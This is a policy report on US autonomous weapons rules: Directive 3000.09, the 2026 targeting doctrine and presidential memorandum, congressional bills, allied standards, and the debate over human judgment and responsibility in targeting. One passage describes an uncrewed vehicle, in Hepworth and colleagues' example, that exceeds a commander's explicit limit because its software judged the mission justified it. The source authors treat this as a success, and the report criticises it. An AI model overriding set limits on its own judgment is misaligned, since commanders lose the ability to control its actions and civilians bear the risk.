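US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets, but not separate software that only proposes targets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by early December no new version was publicly known.

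### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a supervisor can stop but which don't need the supervisor's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

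Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends on whether a human or the weapon selects the target. A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank is not such a group, so a weapon sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous. Army commanders often approve whole categories, such as "heavy rocket launchers", when they draw up the high-payoff target list, but approving a category is not selecting a target under the directive.

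The table applies the definitions to the river-crossing example. The cases are invented, and the classifications are readings of the text, not official rulings.

| Means | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon firing ordinary shells at the battery | Not covered (unguided munitions) | No |
| Homing missile fired at the four launchers the drone is watching | Semi-autonomous | No |
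| Armed drone that searches the woods for any launcher of that model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised system that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at the division's headquarters | Operator-supervised autonomous | No (local defence) |
| Software that ranks the battery above the fuel depot | Not covered (not a weapon system) | No |

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines, even though landmines fit its definition of an autonomous weapon.

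### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

This phrase is deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited in Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security), the United States explained that the right level of judgment changes with the conditions in which a weapon operates. For example, a supervisor may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a commander may have days to plan an attack on a bridge.

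The directive is more specific about how a weapon must support that judgment. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The services must test it against realistic enemy countermeasures and certify that operators have the necessary training.

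A commander might limit the armed drone's search to two square kilometres of woodland and 20 minutes. If the drone found nothing, it would have to stop or ask for instructions. If it hit a vehicle, the commander would have judged the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody would have judged that particular vehicle. The directive allows this in principle, if the reviewing officials consider that level of judgment appropriate.

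Some of these requirements address problems the Patriot crews had in 2003. An officer who orders launchers made ready needs to know whether the system will then fire by itself. The Pentagon added a requirement in the 2023 version that relevant staff be able to understand and audit a weapon's technology and data. Paul Scharre, in notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, linked this requirement to the spread of deep learning since 2012, because deep-learning systems are often hard to explain.

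The directive requires weapons to keep the risk of attacking the wrong thing to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and it gives no figure for what is acceptable. It also sets no minimum review time, so a person who spends 20 seconds approving a target that software has suggested may still count as the operator who selected it.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

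Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new review.

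Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

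Both exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on "materiel". An automatic gun that shot at approaching soldiers would need the review, even if it was guarding a base. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

The first exemption depends on what the Pentagon intends a weapon to do. Tan's example is the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. He writes that they can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The drones are semi-autonomous and exempt if the Pentagon intends them to be used only with an operator making that decision. If it also intends them to have an autonomous mode, they need the review even if operators never switch that mode on. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

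In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A bill in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver and give the reasons for it.

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that it had not yet required any weapon to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The United States may have built few weapons of this kind, or the exemptions may have covered the ones it built.

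Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. He adds that no reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it. The directive does not ban these weapons, but they need approval from a few officials, and the public may not learn when those officials give it.

### Where the directive applies in D3A

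Most of the directive's requirements concern the deliver function.

| Function | What the directive covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Planning to use a weapon within the limits that officials approved | Separate software that proposes or ranks targets, or drafts attack guidance |
| Detect | Target recognition built into a weapon | Unarmed drones, and separate detection software such as Maven's |
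| Deliver | Human judgment over the use of force; limits on time and area | How long an approver must spend, and what evidence the approver must see |
| Assess | Monitoring the weapon for failures and changed conditions | Estimating damage and civilian harm after a strike |

A targeting error can therefore occur without anyone violating the directive. In Minab, people had apparently put the school on a target list years after it stopped being part of the base. A missile that hits the building its operators chose is semi-autonomous at most, and needs no senior review. A system like Lavender, which scored people as possible targets for officers to approve, would not count as a weapon under the directive.

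The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to these cases. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain forces may use AI, according to a CNN story carried by ABC17 News. Researchers increasingly study autonomous weapons and decision-support systems together. A report by SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, compares them by the phases of the targeting cycle in which they work.

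### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 and did not publish it. Bloomberg reported on the revision that June, based on internal documents. According to Amoussou's summary of that report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures. The revised text describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from various operations.

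The sentence that attracted the most attention refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It appears in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article that also relies on Bloomberg and was published on a software company's website. Wondrasek concludes that people will monitor strikes initiated by AI instead of initiating strikes themselves.

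The quoted words don't establish that, because "actions" could mean many things. In the river-crossing example, software might send a drone to look at a clearing as soon as the radar detects a rocket. It might also propose an attack and reserve a gun battery for it, or order the guns to fire unless the duty officer objects within 30 seconds. All three would be actions that AI starts and a person monitors, but only the last removes the need for a person to approve the attack. Without the full text, the public cannot tell which of these the Joint Chiefs meant.

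According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It acknowledges that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but offers no ethical guidelines.

According to Amoussou, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements are about current practice, so they can be true even if the doctrine allows for more autonomy later. They also seem to refer to newer AI software, because Patriot's automatic mode has been able to select and fire at targets for decades.

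The new doctrine does not override the directive, which requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine on autonomous weapons "in accordance with this directive". If AI started an attack with an autonomous weapon, that weapon would still have to pass the senior review or qualify for an exemption or a waiver. The directive would not apply to separate software that sent out the drone or proposed the target.

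### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It requires the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that the forces adopt AI deliberately and that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

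The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if the human approved no attacks beforehand. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties. But its main aim is faster adoption, and it blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy".

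The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. The Pentagon may have missed it, or may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the joint doctrine. Some of the new policy will be secret because the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues. The public doesn't know whether the definitions, the exemptions or the phrase about human judgment have changed.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would be especially concerning given the Patriot shootings, which happened after tests had revealed the misclassification problem but before developers had fully fixed it.

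The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and sets no rule for human judgment.

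The memorandum also addresses who may restrict military AI, the subject of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a California court had ruled in August that a parallel one was unconstitutional retaliation, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter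 than the directive, which permits those that pass review. Under the memorandum, no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that the forces depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary waivers.

### The defence bill

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules for AI in targeting as part of the annual defence bill.

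The House version would extend guidelines to software that the directive leaves out. The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The provision specifically includes target development, weaponeering and recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would cover Maven and the weapon-matching tools the Air Force tested in its DASH experiments.

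The Senate version would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive, which does not define it, and the Senate would apply it to planning, which belongs to the decide function. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text does not describe what the required judgment would look like. The Senate version would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from tracking constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could not remove them by rewriting the directive.

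The House draft lets the Pentagon decide what the guidelines say, so their standards for accuracy and review could be demanding or very general. A Senate panel had approved its version by July 2026. Congress was still debating the bill's contents in early December, so neither provision was law.

### Two proposals for changing the scope

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system. Their definition would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that directs munitions.

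Bondar and Mande's case draws on Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A strike by one small piloted drone can require three to six people to carry out, so neither side can keep adding drones without software to coordinate them. Bondar and Mande expect this software eventually to make decisions at every stage, from detecting a target to choosing how to attack it. If the directive covered only the drones, it would leave out the software that made those decisions.

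The argument is strong when applied to software that orders attacks by itself, but Bondar and Mande describe such software mostly as a future development. Ukraine's Delta system, their main example, combines sensor data, shows commanders the battlefield and helps keep drones from interfering with each other.

They also describe the proposed scope in two ways. Under their formal definition, the directive would still not cover software that recommends a target for an officer to approve, because a person still intervenes. Elsewhere they want to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include almost every targeting tool. The broader version would close that gap but create a lot of work for reviewers. In the DASH experiments, a single fix to one tool's algorithm could have removed most of its invalid recommendations. Fixes like this could wait for months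 if three senior officials had to approve each substantial change.

Bondar and Mande want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training, rather than slow it down. They also want the military to evaluate how systems behave and where they fail as it gives them more autonomy.

Tan's more modest proposal, which Just Security published in July 2026, would keep the existing definitions and explain how they apply to difficult cases. In one of his examples, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. If they do, and the attack violates the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible.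 The Pentagon could settle the first question by stating when a group stops being the one that the operator selected.

Tan also wants the directive to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, but he does not say which category they should fall into. He recognises that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon, which is close to Bondar and Mande's argument.

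The House provision may suit decision-support software better than either proposal. Guidelines written for such software could require the Pentagon to measure error rates and review times without classifying every ranking tool as a weapon. The Pentagon would still need Tan's clarifications for weapons, and something like the formal CSIS definition for software that orders attacks without human approval.

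### British, Australian and NATO policy

The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, carries an article that compares the standards of several allies.

| Country or alliance | Wording on the human role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) |
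| United Kingdom | "Meaningful human control", through "context-appropriate human involvement" | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence (2021, revised 2024) |
| Australia | No standard chosen in doctrine, according to the article | None |

Almost all of these standards rely on the word "appropriate", and none of the quoted phrases specifies an amount of time or evidence. The NATO principles cover AI in defence generally, so they apply to the software that proposes targets as well as to the weapons.

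Britain's use of "control" could matter in practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross also favours meaningful human control, which Wondrasek takes to require a person who can understand, veto and answer for each use of force. An officer who can reject a target but cannot see the intelligence behind it would fail that test, though they might meet a standard of "oversight". But Britain ties control to involvement that suits the context, which gives its commanders much of the flexibility that the American wording allows.

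### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members took up the subject in 2013 and created a group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for concluding a binding treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

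The experts were still discussing a draft, including its definitions, in 2025, and there was no treaty as of September 2026. Tan attributes the slow progress largely to disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. A treaty with a narrow definition would prohibit few of the weapons that states want to build, while a broad definition could include missile defences that many of them have used for decades. A separate Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy had nearly 60 signatories by late 2024 but is not legally binding.

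## Whether human judgment at earlier steps is enough

A commander can approve the criteria for a strike in the afternoon and have a weapon apply them that night, but civilians may arrive in between. Some lawyers and military researchers argue that people control such a strike through the objectives, criteria and limits they set beforehand. Others want a person who can judge, or at least stop, each attack. Both positions are weaker if software has already interpreted the intelligence, because everyone involved may then depend on an interpretation that no human has checked.

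### Control through the targeting process

The law of war does not require a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that these duties fall on the people who decide to attack, and that the test is whether the effects of their decision are lawful. By this reasoning, a weapon that can't recognise civilians may be lawful against warships at sea with no civilians nearby, but unlawful in a town.

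Roorda goes through the six phases of NATO's targeting cycle to show where people make the relevant choices. The alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires staffs to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The commander can also set stricter limits for a weapon or unit if there is reason to doubt it can comply by itself. A weapon that stays within all these limits is carrying out a human decision, and the people who made that decision are responsible for it.

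Roorda thinks autonomous weapons may be lawful in many situations, as long as people decide when and how to use them under the conditions at the time. That condition is harder to meet with a weapon that searches for its own targets. Even if the commander has approved a type of vehicle, NATO's dynamic targeting requires staff to gather more information about a particular vehicle and get approval before attacking it. A drone that hunts for the type skips these steps, unless the limits on its search achieve the same thing.

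Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on targeting courses, wargames and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and found that people negotiate and exercise control throughout the targeting process. Target selection begins with political guidance and continues over several phases. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of targeting, so a debate limited to the last few seconds leaves out most of the work. Ekelhof also doubted that "meaningful human control" was the only or best way to describe the human role, in a guest post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018). Forty-two states endorsed that standard at the UN in September 2025, according to The Cove, though states have never agreed on a definition.

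Ekelhof's research shows where Western forces make their decisions, but it doesn't assess how good those decisions are or imply that automation is safe. Ekelhof thought that new technology could increase human control by helping people understand the battlefield better, but that careless use could cause an "unacceptable loss of control".

### Meaningful human command

Armies already delegate to people they can't watch. Under mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this relationship to machines. They object that meaningful human control requires a supervisor who can step in, and therefore a communications link that the enemy will try to disrupt. Constant supervision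 also removes much of the speed that made the machine attractive.

Hepworth and colleagues use a rescue rather than a strike as their worked example. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery, to put concealment before speed, and to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. They treat this as a success for mission command.

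The vehicle exceeded an explicit limit because its software calculated that the commander's wider purpose justified doing so, which is a worrying precedent for weapons. A commander can approve a longer drive afterwards, but approval means little after a missile has hit a crowd. Some limits on a weapon would have to hold even when the software calculates that breaking them would serve the mission. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can only gain confidence in a machine through testing and experience.

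The term comes from Devitt's earlier chapter (2023), which has the same main title. Devitt proposed an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first study a system in simulation. They would slow the simulation down if the system acts too fast to follow, or speed it up if the system spends weeks crossing an ocean. Then, with expert advice and no time pressure, they would authorise certain actions in certain future circumstances.

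A written directive would give investigators something definite to compare with what the machine did. But a commander's directive would put other people at risk, unlike a patient's, which concerns the patient's own body. Devitt proposes a method but leaves others to set the specific legal and ethical limits and to determine whether autonomous systems will behave predictably enough.

### The case for judgment at the moment of attack

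Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, and both can change after planning. Civilians may enter the area, which raises the expected harm. The rocket battery in the river-crossing example may run out of rockets, which lowers the advantage of destroying it. A commander who approved the attack three hours earlier would not have weighed either change.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group, gives the strictest response. Its 2014 definition of meaningful human control, reproduced in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), requires a commander or operator to be aware of the target area and able to react to any change since planning. That person must also have time to think about the target and the likely harm, and a quick way to stop the attack.

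The ICRC's position is less absolute. Devitt reports that in 2021 it called for effective human supervision, including timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It had earlier also proposed limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. It acknowledged that forces already use some autonomous weapons for specific tasks in narrow circumstances, and it didn't ask for a person to approve every attack on an object. But it doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon is selecting and attacking targets. These rules would require human supervision of a drone that hunts rocket launchers and ban one that hunts their crews.

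Ramos (2026) argues from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the machine-gun team to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

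Ramos concludes that machines should inform decisions to strike but never make them. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks AI lacks the understanding of intent and context needed to tell which. But in his own story, a trained person with good support got it wrong, and he accepts that software able to flag contradictions might have helped. The story supports giving people better information more clearly than it supports leaving the decision to them.

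Ramos also limits his claim to close ground combat and accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. NATO's targeting procedures don't apply to close combat, so the setting he describes has few of the planned limits that Roorda relies on, and the two could agree on a good deal. The harder cases are the settings between open ocean and crowded streets. Sari (2026) notes that autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked targets such as missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are largely absent, but expects machine learning to extend their use to a wider range of places.

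DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control but rejects the demand that someone be able to intervene in every attack. He considers control meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what a system does. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less control in one role calls for more in another. He compares this trade-off to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead in the park but stays ready to grab the neighbour's child near the road.

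Yet one of DiNapoli's hypotheticals is a good argument for judgment at the last moment. An autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they turn into a quieter one, and fires, killing several civilians. One block later, there would have been no civilians. DiNapoli thinks the strike may have been lawful and that a person might still have waited. The legal point is debatable, since attackers must take feasible precautions and waiting for one more block may have been feasible. A programmer could also have told the drone to wait, but would have had to think of the situation beforehand, which a person watching would not need to do.

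Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons can be programmed to follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do.

The power to intervene is also of limited use without guidance on when to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive and distinguished control through design from a "finger on the button". They found no specific guidelines on when an operator should override a weapon. They also quote an American statement to the UN that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little or no judgment, and that automation can itself be a way to implement human judgment.

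### When software has already interpreted the evidence

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, discusses the use of AI agents built on large language models to combine intelligence. Suppose a commander says in plain language that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. An agent could choose which sensors to use and which conflicting reports to rely on, link a patch of blue picked up by three cameras to the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck. Older software could hardly do this, because programmers had to anticipate its goals.

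These abilities also move decisions away from people. The agent breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, interprets its instructions, and decides when the evidence is good enough and when to ask a human. Its memory of earlier events can change how it treats later ones. Davidovic argues that using such agents to combine data for lethal strikes can't meet the standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the latest UN draft.

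Davidovic requires, at minimum, that human judgment be part of the explanation for why a force hit one target and not another. Davidovic compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. If an agent chooses the evidence in targeting, Davidovic regards the final human sign-off as little more than "window-dressing".

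The fictional account of a strike that Airwars published with the AI Now Institute shows how this could happen with several simpler tools. Software flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and an automatic translation of its text message includes the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Telecoms records link the phone to a man called Christo. Another program scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, the minimum to be counted as a member. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Commanders send a drone, and its software labels four people loading the trucks as men of military age.

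People approve the important steps in this story, but each person works from something a machine has translated, matched or scored. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, describes the tools in the project with Airwars as "chained together, each with their own pitfalls". The story is an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often real analysts face such conditions.

Davidovic accepts that humans may make the final decisions, so American commanders' assurance that they do doesn't answer this argument. A better reply is that the software does less than critics fear. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains that algorithms do not take in raw data and produce an approved target by themselves. The Maven Smart System hosts separate tools for separate tasks. But the same commentary warns that technology may come to drive human decisions instead of enabling them. Davidovic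 acknowledges that it is unclear how far forces have gone in using language-model agents to combine data. Davidovic also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that such an agent is central to Lattice, the Anduril command system used as an example in the argument.

Another objection is that commanders have always depended on other people's summaries. Ramos, for example, could not see what his snipers saw. But a commander can ask a sniper or an analyst what they left out, and can hold them responsible for the answer. An agent can also answer, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that shaped its choice.

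If people control strikes mainly through intelligence work, as Ekelhof estimates, handing that work to AI agents removes much of the control that was supposed to make a human at the trigger unnecessary. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks their judgment is too remote if neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain the outcome. Real-time supervision would not solve this, because only another AI system could keep up.

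Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends some rules that the language model can't reinterpret, a limit on how far human judgment may be from the result, and better testing, including tests of people and machines working together.

### Civilians who arrive after approval

A hypothetical case can test these arguments. A commander authorises an armed drone to search two square kilometres of woodland for 20 minutes and attack any launcher of one model. Four launchers are in the area, with 12 soldiers.

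| Time | What happens | Who could notice the danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The commander approves the search | Planners and lawyers, if they think of villagers fleeing into the woods |
| 21:00 | The operator launches the drone | Nobody can see civilians yet, but the operator could learn that shelling has started near the village |
| 21:08 | Twelve villagers take shelter beside the launchers | An analyst, if a surveillance drone is watching that clearing |
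| 21:12 | The armed drone recognises a launcher and attacks | A supervisor with a live video link, or the drone's software if it can detect the extra people |
| 21:30 | Staff assess the damage | Analysts, too late for the villagers |

The launchers meet every approved criterion. The risk from the delay depends on how often civilians come to the clearing. If they arrive at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance of an arrival within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*t*/10). That is 27% for the 3 hours 12 minutes after the commander's approval, but only 2% for the 12 minutes after launch, so a new decision at launch removes most of the risk on a quiet night. If shelling drives people out of the village and they arrive once an hour on average, the risk in those 12 minutes rises to 18%, so early approval is less reliable when fighting is displacing civilians.

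In Roorda's view, the limits must make the attack lawful even if nobody looks again. The planners could shorten the search, forbid it while the village is under fire, or choose another weapon. The duty to take precautions continues during the attack, so an analyst who saw the villagers at 21:08 would have to warn the operator, who would have to stop the drone if possible. If nobody could reasonably have expected the villagers or seen them, the attack might be lawful even though they died, because proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected. Hepworth and colleagues would put the same limits into the commander's intent, and would need to make them binding if the link failed.

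The ICRC's position requires a supervisor who can stop the drone at 21:12. If the enemy jams the link, the drone should break off, and the launchers may survive to fire at the river crossing. ICRAC would also require the supervisor to have enough time to think about this particular attack. DiNapoli might accept a drone with nobody watching, if tests had shown that it reliably turned away when it detected more people than the launcher crews could account for.

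Davidovic's argument matters most when a person is supervising the attack. Suppose the supervisor sees a map, not the video, and the software has labelled all 24 people as soldiers because people standing beside launchers usually are. The supervisor has a working link, enough time and the authority to refuse, but approves the attack. A supervisor who knew that four launchers need only about 12 soldiers might question the number, but only if the screen displayed it. The supervisor needs access to the original video, or a fixed rule that makes the software report people whose presence it can't explain. Neither would help much if the supervisor had to watch a hundred other attacks as well.

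### Who answers for an error

Some critics fear that nobody would be responsible for the villagers' deaths, a problem they call the responsibility gap. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people make decisions at every level up to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

Who in that chain is to blame depends on the error. In an example from DiNapoli, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, or the real target wore no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be. If it could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, whoever trained the operators may be at fault.

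Under Devitt's conditions, a person is morally responsible only if they are free to decide, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and can foresee the consequences. In the case of the woods, the commander would be to blame for approving the search after a warning that villagers were likely to flee there. The operator would be to blame for seeing the villagers and doing nothing, and the developer for assuring the force, without having tested the drone, that it could detect a crowd at night.

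Everyone may also have acted reasonably. The commander would then still have to account for the decision, as Ramos did, without necessarily being guilty of anything. The reply from Hepworth and colleagues shows that there is always someone to question, though it's possible that no one is at fault. That isn't unique to autonomous weapons. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also followed the rules of engagement, according to the British inquiry.

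The Cove cites the command responsibility rules in Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of war, which hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish violations by their subordinates. A machine can't commit a violation in that sense, so a case against the commander would probably have to concern the commander's own decision to use it. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done, but Australia has published no standard for applying it to an AI recommendation. In The Cove's scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target proposed by an ally's model, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give advice.

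Blame may also fall on the nearest person instead of the one who could have prevented the error. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or introduced the system faced any known consequences. A supervisor with a few seconds to check a drone's target could be blamed in the same way.

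AI agents would make the investigation harder. Because an agent's memory changes, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. Davidovic points out that investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted on information they didn't have.

Good records would help, and The Cove suggests that before each approval the operator should read out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the name of the model and the source of its data, and that the unit should keep a record for later review. Such records are of little use to victims if the force never admits its part in a strike. Airwars investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit the car. It reported that an American admission in the case would be the first acknowledgement by any military of civilian harm from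 AI-assisted strikes.
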